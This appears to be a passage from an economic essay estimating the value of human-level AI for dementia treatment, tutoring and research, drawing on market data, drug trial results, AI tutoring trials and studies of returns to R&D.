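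About 57 million people had dementia in 2021, and nearly 10 million develop it each year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026). Dementia cost the world $1.3 trillion in 2019. About half of that was the value of unpaid care by relatives and friends, who spend an average of five hours a day on it. Most of the rest goes on paid social care, and medical treatment is a much smaller part. UN News' *Improve support for rising numbers living with dementia, urges WHO* gives forecasts of 78 million cases in 2030 and a yearly cost of $1.7 trillion to $2.8 trillion, depending on how care costs are accounted for.

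The Alzheimer's Association's *About Alzheimer's* puts the cost of dementia in the United States at $409 billion for 2026. That figure can't include unpaid care, which alone was worth more than $446 billion in 2025.

These totals depend heavily on the price of an hour of care. The American figure is based on about $23 an hour for unpaid care. Worldwide, families provide 133 billion hours a year, according to Alzheimer's Disease International's *Dementia fact sheet*. Unpaid care makes up half of the $1.3 trillion global cost, or about $5 an hour. At the American rate, dementia would cost the world about $3.7 trillion a year. *The worldwide costs of dementia 2015 and comparisons with 2010* reports that 86% of the cost in 2015 fell in high-income countries, although most patients live elsewhere. This is partly because an hour of care is priced higher in those countries.

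### Putting a value on better health

The cost of care leaves out the main benefit of a treatment, which is that patients keep their minds for longer. Economists therefore add the two:

value of a treatment = healthy years gained × value of a healthy year + care avoided

Economists usually derive the value of a healthy year from the value of a statistical life. They treat a life's value as the sum of the values of its remaining years, discounting later years for the delay and for the chance of dying before reaching them. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $11.5 million and she has about 40 years left, each year is worth roughly $420,000 at a 2% discount rate.

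Murphy and Topel (2006) used such values in *The Value of Health and Longevity* to estimate that gains in American life expectancy after 1970 had added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth, equal to half of GDP. They also estimated that cutting cancer deaths by 1% would be worth about $500 billion.

Ellison, Scott and Sinclair (2021), in *All's Well That Ages Well*, applied a similar model to ageing itself. They estimated that a treatment that slowed ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $37.6 trillion, and one that added ten years would be worth $366.8 trillion. These are one-off sums. At the model's 2% interest rate, the ten-year figure is equivalent to about $7 trillion a year, or a third of US GDP in 2019.

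The same model values the complete eradication of dementia, and the result is surprisingly modest.

| Value to one American | At age 40 | At age 60 | At age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradicating dementia | $155,600 | $247,200 | $397,100 |
| Eradicating cancer | $749,400 | $840,600 | $436,700 |
| Slowing ageing to add one year of life | $333,900 | $378,500 | $380,200 |

Dementia usually begins late in life, so a 40-year-old heavily discounts the benefit of treating it, and many people who escaped it would soon die of something else. Slower ageing delays dementia and these other diseases together. Ellison and colleagues also found that health matters more than length of life. A 60-year-old would pay up to $570,800 for an extra year of good health within the same lifespan, but only $285,600 for an extra year of life if health kept declining at the usual rate.

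The trillion-dollar estimates are generous because they assume everyone gets the treatment at once and don't subtract what it costs. An earlier study by Dana Goldman and colleagues valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51, while Ellison and colleagues get $75 trillion for two years. When they use Goldman's discount rate and value of life, and count only people over 50, their figure falls to $21 trillion. They attribute the remaining gap to Goldman's assumption that the improvement arrives gradually.

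The paper's total is also hard to reconcile with its values per person. The lowest value it gives for an extra year from slower ageing is $178,700, for a newborn. Even at that value, the total for 325 million Americans would be $58 trillion, about twice the $29.7 trillion the paper gives for everyone alive in 2017. The headline figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The most relevant study, *The Value of Delaying Alzheimer's Disease Onset* (2014) by Julie Zissimopoulos, Eileen Crimmins and Patricia St. Clair, simulated a five-year delay for people about to develop Alzheimer's. It valued the delay at about $511,000 per person, or roughly $100,000 per year. Spending on paid care rose slightly because people lived longer. The savings came from unpaid care, so a health insurer that paid for a drug that delayed the disease would not recover the cost.

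### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two drugs now on sale slow Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Lecanemab (brand name Leqembi), from Eisai and Biogen, had sales of about $202 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year (Santhosh, 2026, *Biogen tops quarterly estimates on rare-disease drug strength*). Donanemab (Kisunla) brought in $193 million, up from $70 million (Eli Lilly, 2026, *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance*). Their combined sales are running at $1.6 billion a year, less than half a percent of what the United States alone spends on dementia care.

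Lecanemab launched in the United States at a list price of $26,500 a year, and donanemab at about $32,000 for the first year. If all 7 million Americans with Alzheimer's took lecanemab at that price, sales would be $186 billion a year. But both drugs are only for the early stages of the disease. In Spain, just 20,000 of 800,000 patients would qualify, according to El Español's *678 días esperando los nuevos fármacos contra el alzhéimer* (2026). If the same 2.5% qualified in the United States, 175,000 people could take lecanemab, and the total addressable market would be $4.6 billion a year.

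The Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab have a small benefit. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab scored 0.45 points better than those on a placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, the psychiatrist Rob Howard told Switch TV. Both drugs delay the move to moderate disease by about four to six months, according to Ashtons' *NHS Rejects Donanemab and Lecanemab in Final Draft Alzheimer's Guidance* (2025).

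*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 trials of seven drugs and concluded that such drugs make no meaningful difference to patients. But 15 of those trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so the pooled result is weak evidence about the two drugs that regulators approved. Still, in their own trials the approved drugs delayed decline by only a few months, and some doctors doubt that patients would notice the delay.

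Eisai argues that the benefit grows with time. After five years, 31% of patients who took lecanemab had reached moderate or severe dementia, compared with 48.7% of an outside group of untreated patients (RTTNews, *Eisai, Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Data Showing Sustained Alzheimer's Benefit*, 2026). The comparison probably overstates the drug's benefit, because only 351 patients had taken it continuously for up to five years, and those who did badly were more likely to have stopped.

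The main side effects are swelling and small bleeds in the brain. In the main trials, scans showed swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% on donanemab. Most had no symptoms, but a few cases were fatal, so every patient needs repeated brain scans.

Early sales fell well short of expectations. Eisai had hoped to have 10,000 Americans on lecanemab by March 2024, but about 2,000 were taking it that January. Before treatment, patients must see a specialist and have an amyloid test and a scan, and specialists are scarce. McNulty (2026) reports in *Alzheimer Disease Referral Pathways Strain Under Push for Early Detection* that clinicians at a meeting in Cleveland said finding patients was no longer the hardest step. Reuben (2026) notes in *Alzheimer's Disease Treatment Selection* that some patients also hesitate.

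Lecanemab's sales have lately beaten analysts' forecasts, which were $130.6 million for the third quarter, according to Reuters' *Biogen dépasse les prévisions pour le troisième trimestre*. Since August, Americans have been able to start treatment with weekly injections at home instead of infusions in a clinic, though they still need the scans, according to Eisai and Biogen's *LEQEMBI IQLIK® (lecanemab-irmb) Autoinjector for Initiation of Therapy Now Available* (2026). Many donanemab patients can stop treatment after 76 weeks or earlier because the amyloid returns so slowly, a Lilly executive says in Psychiatric Times' *Developments in Donanemab With Brandy Matthews, MD* (2026). This limits what Lilly can earn from each patient.

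Public health systems are the other obstacle. In July 2026, Spain refused for the second time to pay for either drug. NICE, the agency that advises the National Health Service in England, rejected lecanemab because the benefit was small and the infusions and monitoring were expensive (*Lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2025)). NICE has had to reconsider both drugs after their makers won appeals, according to Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026).

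NICE normally accepted a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year at the time, and donanemab cost five to six times its limit, The Independent reported. That is at most £180,000, or about $240,000, per healthy year. The economists value a year of life at $420,000, so by their measure the drug would be well worth its cost. The two standards differ because NICE has a fixed budget and asks what other care it would have to give up, while the economists ask what well-off Americans would pay to stay healthy. Drug companies mostly sell to buyers who, like NICE, weigh a drug against the other care they could fund.

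### An example: one year's delay

Suppose a new drug delays decline by a year, at least twice as long as current drugs do, and 175,000 Americans take one course of it. Each patient spends a year in early Alzheimer's instead of moderate dementia. If that improvement is worth a third of a healthy year, and a healthy year is worth the $570,800 in Ellison's model, the health gain is worth about $190,000 per patient.

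The safest estimate of the care avoided counts only unpaid care, since the simulation by Zissimopoulos and colleagues found no saving in paid care. If Alzheimer's makes up 65% of cases, about 10.8 million Americans have some form of dementia, and unpaid care comes to $41,000 per person per year. The drug is assumed to cost $32,000, the same as a year of donanemab, and its maker is assumed to earn a 26% net profit margin, which was Lilly's overall margin in the third quarter.

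| | Per patient | 175,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Better health | $190,000 | $33 billion |
| Unpaid care avoided | $41,000 | $7 billion |
| Social value | $231,000 | $40 billion |
| Sales | $32,000 | $5.6 billion |
| Profit | $8,500 | $1.5 billion |

The maker's profit is about 4% of the social value. If a healthy year is valued at $100,000, the social value falls to $13 billion and the profit is 11% of it. This profit estimate is probably too high, because Lilly's margin comes mostly from very successful diabetes and obesity drugs. The sales also happen only once, since after the first wave the maker can treat only newly eligible people.

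An analyst who assumed that all 7 million Americans with Alzheimer's took the drug, regardless of stage, would estimate its social value at $1.6 trillion. That is about a thousand times the profit in the table for the same drug at the same price.

### What AI has contributed so far

Drug developers use AI to choose a target in the body, design a molecule that acts on it and select patients for trials. The best-known example of the first two uses is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

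Trials have three phases, which mainly test safety, then early signs of benefit, then benefit in large groups. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed phase 2, which is close to the usual rate, though only ten drugs had got that far. AI seems to be good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the chosen biological target treats the disease, and the evidence that AI improves the choice of target is weak.

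Suppose that half of drugs pass phase 1, 40% of those pass phase 2 and 60% of the remainder pass phase 3, so that 12% succeed overall. Raising the phase 1 rate to 85% would raise the overall success rate to about 20%. That would be very valuable, but about four in five drugs would still fail. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill whose designers relied heavily on computer simulation, had succeeded in phase 3, although people disagree about whether it counts as AI-designed.

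There has been much less for dementia. DSP-0038, which the AI company Exscientia helped design, entered phase 1 trials in 2021, but it targets the hallucinations and delusions that some Alzheimer's patients have and would not slow their cognitive decline.

AI may help more with choosing patients. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge reanalysed a trial of lanabecestat, a failed Alzheimer's drug, using AI to predict how fast each patient would have declined. Among patients predicted to decline slowly, the drug appeared to slow the loss of function by 46%. Results from groups chosen after a trial has ended are often misleading, so only a new trial could confirm this.

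### How far AI could shorten the wait

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. AI would act as a biologist that designs and directs experiments, and millions of copies could work at once. He expected this to make Alzheimer's preventable, perhaps by fairly simple means once scientists understood the cause. He thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse.

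Amodei's prediction counts from when such AI arrives, so two years is too early to judge it. AI has become far more capable since then, and drug companies such as Bristol-Myers Squibb report large time savings on some research tasks. But the new dementia treatments come from older research. Eisai and BioArctic, the Swedish company that discovered lecanemab, agreed to develop it in 2007, according to BioArctic's *Sales of Leqembi totaled 32.2 billion yen in the third quarter 2026* (2026). The drug reached American patients in 2023, and designing the molecule much faster would have saved little of those 16 years.

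Amodei answers that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and he gives Alzheimer's drugs as an example. Calculations from one trial result support him. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that diranersen, an experimental drug that lowers another protein, tau, slowed decline by 38% over 96 weeks, a difference of 1.09 points. If patients decline steadily, a drug that stopped the decline completely would produce the same difference in about 36 weeks. Alternatively, a 96-week trial of such a drug would need only about a seventh as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect.

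Diranersen shows how hard it is to find such a drug. The trial had already missed its main goal in May, according to *Biogen Aktie* (2026), and the 38% figure is for the best-performing dose. Alzheimer's drug development has one of the worst records in medicine. *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* (2014), by Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues, put the failure rate between 2002 and 2012 at 99.6%. AI could improve on this by working out what causes the disease, as Amodei expects, but rentosertib and the other early successes are not evidence that it can.

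Prevention is harder to speed up, even with a perfect drug, because healthy people have no decline to stop. Eisai's trial of lecanemab in people who have amyloid but no symptoms began in July 2020 and finished recruiting in October 2024. Each participant stays for four years, so the last will finish around October 2028. AI could shorten the recruitment by finding suitable people faster, but it can't shorten the four years. The whole trial takes more than eight years, which is most of the decade into which Amodei wants to fit a century of progress.

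Regulators could avoid the wait by approving drugs based on a blood test or scan that predicts later decline. They have already tried this with amyloid. In Eisai's *New Three-Year Real-World LEQEMBI(R) Data Presented at CTAD 2026* (2026), lecanemab had cleared the amyloid from 33 of the 43 patients scanned before and after treatment, but a drug can succeed on the scan and still delay decline by only a few months. AI might find a better marker, but researchers would have to follow patients for years to show that it predicts who stays well, unless older studies had already stored the right samples.

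## Tutoring

Tutoring is easier to study than most markets for human-level AI because anyone with a phone can already ask an AI to explain fractions, whereas products such as a cure for dementia don't exist yet. An analyst could start estimating the market's size from what families pay for private tutoring, what the world spends on education, or what better-taught pupils later earn.

Market-research firms measure the tutoring market by what families pay now. IMARC Group's *Private Tutoring Market* puts it at $133.8 billion for 2025. GII Research's *Private Tutoring Global Market Report* gives $131 billion, rising to $209 billion in 2030, and *Global Private Tutoring Market Size Study & Forecast* gives $104.5 billion for 2024. Fortune Business Insights' *Private Tutoring Market Size Share Industry Trends Growth and Forecast 2034* gives only $67 billion for 2025. IMARC's figure for that year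 is about twice Fortune's, so the two firms are probably counting different things. All four estimates leave out pupils whose families can't afford a tutor, and these pupils could be most of an AI tutor's customers.

The world spends about $5.5 trillion a year on education, according to GlobeChart's *Global Education Spending*. This is plausible, at a little under 5% of world GDP. None of the four tutoring estimates uses this total. It would be a poor basis for one because it includes spending on buildings, meals and childcare, which an AI tutor doesn't provide.

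Later earnings are the closest measure of tutoring's social value, but the hardest to estimate. UNESCO (2025) estimates that governments lose $1.1 trillion a year in revenue because of early school leavers, not counting the pupils' own losses. Suppose, as a rough guess, that good tutoring raises a person's later pay by 3%. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so the gain would be $1.5 trillion a year, but only once every worker had been tutored as a child, around fifty years from now.

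### A bottom-up estimate

A company selling an AI tutor would more likely multiply the number of pupils by a price:

1.5 billion pupils × $20 a month × 12 = $360 billion a year

1.5 billion pupils × $1 a month × 12 = $18 billion a year

The number of pupils is about right. GlobeChart's *Global Education* counts 752 million in primary school, 580 million in secondary school and 260 million in higher education, or 1.59 billion in all. Excluding higher education leaves 1.33 billion and lowers the larger estimate to $320 billion.

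The price is much less certain. The poorest countries spend less than $500 a year on a pupil's whole education, so $240 for software would use about half of that budget. The World Bank's *Education Finance Watch* (2024) reports that spending per child worldwide has stagnated or fallen, so these countries have little room to spend more.

Even $20 a month is high compared with current spending. In a survey that Fortune Business Insights cites, 43% of students had received private tuition. If that were true of all 1.59 billion students, IMARC's $133.8 billion would come to about $16 a month for each tutored student. On that basis, the $360 billion estimate assumes that every student in the world pays more for an AI tutor than tutored students now pay, on average, for a human one. The survey may over-represent richer families, in which case fewer students have tutors and the true average is higher.

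### How much human tutoring helps

Researchers express gains from teaching in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor scored two standard deviations above pupils in ordinary classes (recounted in De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). A gain that large would lift an average pupil above about 98% of the others.

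Later studies have found much smaller effects than Bloom did. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* reports that replications of his result average about 0.5 standard deviations. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a review of 36 studies that found 0.32, enough to lift an average pupil above about 63% of the others. Valuing tutoring by Bloom's figure therefore overstates its effect about sixfold. An effect of 0.32 is still large for education, where the median randomised trial in poorer countries finds 0.10.

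Human tutoring is also expensive. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year. An AI that produced the same 0.3 effect for a few dollars would be a bargain.

### Trials of AI tutors

In several trials, teachers built the AI into their lessons. De Simone's team offered Nigerian pupils twelve after-school sessions with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot, which they used in pairs while a teacher kept them on task. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, teachers in Sierra Leone planned half of their maths lessons around Google's model. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), by Li, Bray and colleagues, lecturers designed their own tools, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview.

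Other trials left more to the student. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online teaching site Khan Academy, in remedial maths classes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish pupils either plain GPT-4 or a version that offered hints and withheld answers (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller compared a purpose-built AI physics tutor with a class (Harvard Gazette, *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course*, 2024).

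Two trials compared AI tutors with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial in British secondary schools. *StudentBench* (2026), by Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, reports one that prepared students for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools.

| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison | Result (SD = standard deviations) |
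|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | 759 tested | 6 weeks | No programme | +0.23 SD |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763 | 8 weeks | Standard lessons | +0.26 SD |
| 19 universities, applied science and maths | 7,200 | Full terms, over three semesters | Classes that started a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Tennessee, maths | 1,101 to 1,616 a term | 2 school years | Usual remedial lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
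| Turkey, maths | About 1,000 | 4 sessions | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot 17% worse, guided tutor no different |
| Harvard, physics | 194 | 2 lessons | Active-learning class | About twice the gain |
| Britain, maths | 165 | Single chats | Human tutors | 66.2% solved new problems, against 60.7% |
| GRE preparation | 2,383 | 1 hour | Human tutors, or none | Equivalent to human tutors |

The teacher-led trials produced gains close to the 0.3 standard deviations of human tutoring, though each has a weakness. In Nigeria, half of the comparison group and 36% of the AI group never took the final test, and the AI group also had up to 18 hours of extra lessons. The result is more credible because the AI group also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own exam, which covered the whole year. De Simone and colleagues equate the programme with 1.5 to 2 years of schooling, but that figure is high largely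 because a year of school in poorer countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. In Sierra Leone, the data are compatible with a gain of 0.03 to 0.49, and the pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

Khanmigo did much worse, probably because pupils hardly used it. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were about what Khan Academy's exercises produce without AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, instead stresses the 0.14 estimated for a full year of active participation. That figure fairly reflects what the whole programme can do for pupils who stay in it, but it doesn't show that the AI was responsible.

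A tutor that starts the conversation might do better than one that waits for questions. Asher and colleagues taught 400 adults to set up equations in sessions of about 20 minutes. An AI that questioned them after every attempt raised scores by 0.24 standard deviations compared with written explanations, although the AI sessions took nearly twice as long. But the participants were paid volunteers. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how much pupils wrote to it.

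The GRE result is the best evidence that the AI itself can teach. Students who spent an hour with a general-purpose model, which had only two short sets of instructions, gained about as much as those who spent an hour with an expert. The AI-tutored students got 1.5 to 2 more answers right out of 27 than students with no tutoring. But the students took the test immediately afterwards, and the researchers could not establish that AI and expert tutoring were equivalent for the verbal section alone.

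Long-term evidence is scarce. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found few studies that check whether pupils remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere. Dropouts are another problem. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 over usual revision for British pupils who used the Medly platform to study for school science exams. However, 31% of the 929 pupils left before the final test, and more of them were from the comparison group.

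### When AI help makes pupils worse

In the Turkish trial, pupils with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the comparison group while practising, and those with a guided version scored 127% higher, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. On a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than the comparison group, apparently because they had let it solve the problems for them. The guided version removed this harm, but its users learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

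*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this among 148 university students. Those who got an AI tutor earlier did better on homework but no better on exams.

Plain chatbots can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who used AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and still did somewhat better a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students can therefore use the same product to learn or to do their homework for them, and the seller has limited control over how they use it.

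### Why sales may stay small

Many pupils want the answer more than they want to learn. A company selling a tutor that withholds answers has to compete with free chatbots that give them.

Chegg, an American company that sold homework help by subscription, lost much of its business to those chatbots. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff (South, 2025, *Chegg Earnings*). Its latest quarterly revenue was $105 million, with a net loss of $36 million. Students still got homework answers, but most of the money they had paid Chegg did not go to another tutoring company. Chegg is now turning to workplace training, a market of more than $40 billion, where it expected about $70 million of sales in 2025, less than 0.2% of that market.

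A good AI tutor is also very cheap to provide. Northcutt and colleagues put an hour with a human tutor at $75. Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model that anyone can download, matched the human tutors for less than seven cents an hour. Two hours a week over a 40-week school year would cost about $5 with Gemma and $6,000 with a human tutor. Paying for a better model may not help much, since GPT-5.5 Pro cost 20 times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash for a similar gain. Competition would therefore push prices towards a few dollars a year, and pupils would keep most of the value as consumer surplus.

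The Tennessee programme cost about $15 per pupil a year. At that price, serving 1.5 billion pupils would bring in $22.5 billion a year, close to the lower of the two bottom-up estimates.

Even that assumes schools buy the product and pupils use it. In another study, pupils who were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. Schools have little reason to renew a subscription that pupils barely use. One district told its teachers that extra help must come from a human. *Optimizing AI's Role in K-12 Education* (Sexton, 2026) describes a wider effort to reduce the use of technology in American classrooms, where many people blame it for falling test scores.

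The best argument for high revenue is that families buy tutoring to get ahead of other families. IMARC attributes much of the demand to exam pressure in China, India, South Korea and Japan. Parents facing that pressure might pay well for anything slightly better than the free tutor every other child has. But if all candidates for a fixed number of university places improve equally, the same ones get in, and the fees overstate what tutoring is worth to society.

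### The value of schooling when AI can do the work

Estimates of tutoring's value based on later earnings assume that employers will keep paying more for educated people. Human-level AI could end that premium. Suppose a 12-year-old will earn $50,000 a year from age 22 to 64, and tutoring raises her pay by 3%, or $1,500 a year. At a 5% discount rate, the extra pay is worth about $17,000 today. That value falls to $7,500 if human-level AI eliminates the extra pay twenty years from now, when she is 32, and to zero if it does so within ten years, before she starts work.

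Until then, schooling might be worth more than it is now to people who can do the weak-link tasks that AI can't. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that better-taught people will use AI better, learn still more from it, and so keep improving. Their experiment tests only the first step, whether AI can teach.

Education has value that wages don't measure, since people like to understand things and a democracy needs informed voters. The reliability of an estimate based on earnings depends heavily on the pupil's age. A university student who will start work next year can expect to benefit from better teaching before human-level AI arrives. A six-year-old would receive nearly all of the extra pay more than fifteen years from now, so forecasts that use today's wages are least reliable for primary schools, which have almost half of the world's pupils.

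## Research and invention

Everyone can use a research result at once and it never wears out, whereas a bookkeeper has to start again for each client. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of calculus, which mathematicians invented once, in the seventeenth century, and people have used ever since. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not Charles Jones of Stanford.) Nobody could estimate the value of calculus from what its inventors were paid.

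Spillovers are the effects of an invention on people other than its inventor. Rivals copy a new product, and its buyers gain consumer surplus. Later researchers build on it in ways nobody foresaw. Satellite navigation relies on Einstein's general relativity, for instance, and ride-hailing apps rely on satellite navigation. Some spillovers are harmful. A firm that learns to make a machine slightly more cheaply may take its rivals' customers and earn a fortune, although society gains only the small saving. Several laboratories may also pay for the same discovery in a race to publish it first.

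### What the world spends on research and gets back

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that the world may have spent $3.8 trillion on research and development (R&D) in 2024. The total depends on how statisticians convert currencies. The OECD adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which puts China level with the United States at about $1 trillion each. At market exchange rates, China spends half as much as the United States and the European Union's spending is also lower, so the world total would be about $3.1 trillion or less. Businesses do 73% of the R&D in OECD member countries.

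*End of Year Edition* (2025), from WIPO, the UN's patent agency, puts research spending in the same year at $2.87 trillion in 2015 prices. WIPO has since forecast $3.4 trillion for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (2026). That would be an 18% rise in two years, but WIPO's series was growing by about 3% a year, so the two figures probably use different prices. WIPO puts research spending at about 2% of world GDP.

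To find out what this money buys, Jones and Summers imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves one year's research budget. Every later invention arrives a year late, so in each future year the country is poorer by one year's growth. The value of a dollar of research is therefore

benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x/y is the share of GDP spent on research. The long-run American figures are 1.8% for growth and 2.7% for research. At a 5% discount rate this gives

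(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

so a dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits in today's money. The average includes failed projects, because the budget paid for those too. At a 10% discount rate the benefit is $6.70.

The calculation assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and that its benefits start immediately. Jones and Summers test these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
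|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, and benefits start at once | $13.30 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Costs include firms' net investment in buildings and machines | $5.30 |
| Costs include all the extra capital that growth requires | $4.00 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |
| Benefits include longer lives, valued conservatively | $15.80 |

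A conservative estimate for the United States is that each dollar spent on research is worth about $5 to society. At that rate, the $3.8 trillion spent worldwide in 2024 would be worth a one-off sum of $19 trillion. This is only a rough guide, since it applies an American estimate to the whole world.

Companies that do research keep only part of the value it creates. Jones and Summers cite a review that puts a firm's return on its own R&D at 20–30% a year, whereas their formula implies a return to society of 67%. A company that sells AI to researchers can receive an even smaller share. Suppose that $1 million of research creates $5 million of value, and that AI can do the same research for $100,000. Society still gets the $5 million, but the AI company's revenue is $100,000, or 2% of that value.

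### Research or ordinary work

Several heads of AI companies expect research to be AI's main contribution. Three of the five benefits that Dario Amodei lists in *Machines of Loving Grace* come from research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy".

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this view in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to create more value by doing ordinary jobs than by doing R&D. Both soon co-founded Mechanize, the start-up that treats all wages as its market, so they have a commercial interest in being right.

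Erdil and Barnett's main evidence is a breakdown of American growth. Output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research contributed about the same amount. Together, the two account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more and better equipment. Most of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of methods that other firms already used.

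This conflicts less with Jones and Summers than it seems. If research adds only 0.4 points a year to growth, their formula still gives a benefit of $3 for each dollar spent. Research can be an excellent investment and still account for a small part of growth, because countries spend so little on it.

One-fifth is probably too low, though. In standard growth theory, firms buy more equipment partly because new technology makes it worthwhile, and without better technology the benefits of extra machines would eventually run out. When this effect is included, 0.4 points of growth from research leads to about 0.6 points in the long run, which is nearly a third of the total and raises the benefit to $4.40 per dollar.

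Erdil and Barnett also compare how more workers and more research would affect output. A 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that 1% more research has around a fifth of that effect. They calculate that even if research caused all the growth in productivity that labour and capital don't explain, its effect would be about 0.3%, half that of labour. They say the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If American wages total $18 trillion, as Mechanize estimates, that ratio implies researchers earn about $900 billion. The true figure must be lower, because total American R&D spending is about $1 trillion and also covers laboratories and equipment.

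Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes more than abstract reasoning. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including writing papers and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would need to use software and equipment, work with colleagues and keep a project going for months. They argue that such an AI could also do most other jobs, which are worth more in total than research.

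Critics have replied that AI doesn't have to replace whole researchers to transform research. Science depends on its best ideas, so a system that is brilliant once in a hundred attempts can be useful in a laboratory, even if it is too unreliable for accounting. Researchers can try things that fail, face fewer rules than surgeons or lawyers, and are expensive to employ. If AI that can do skilled work is scarce at first, companies have good reason to use it where people cost most. Governments may also put weapons and chip design ahead of consumer goods, even if ordinary automation would add more to GDP.

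Another objection is that GDP is the wrong measure. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it added to output, as the estimates for dementia and ageing suggest. In the table, accounting for health raises the return on research by only a fifth, but with less cautious assumptions Jones and Summers get $31.90 per dollar, more than twice their starting figure.

Erdil and Barnett's case is much stronger for revenue than for social value. Employers pay for ordinary work because they keep most of what it produces, while much of the benefit of research goes to people who pay nothing for it. Erdil and Barnett's advice that AI companies work on office tasks before trying to build a Nobel-level scientist could therefore be commercially sound even if the scientist would do more good.

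### Experiments and equipment

Most research needs experiments as well as thought, and unlimited thinking is worth little to a laboratory that is waiting for its cell cultures to grow. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, research can't speed up indefinitely through thinking alone. In a standard production formula, the most that free and unlimited thinking could multiply the output of research is

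(1 / s)^(e / (1 − e))

where s is the share of research costs that goes on experiments and e is the elasticity. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing. If the same number applied to research, the results would be as follows.

| Experiments' share of research costs | Largest possible increase in output |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 5 times |
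| 10% | More than 200 times |

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for research, and if it is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. But the table shows why AI could transform mathematics long before it transforms medicine. For the same reason, Epoch AI doubts that AI could improve itself very far without more computing power for experiments.

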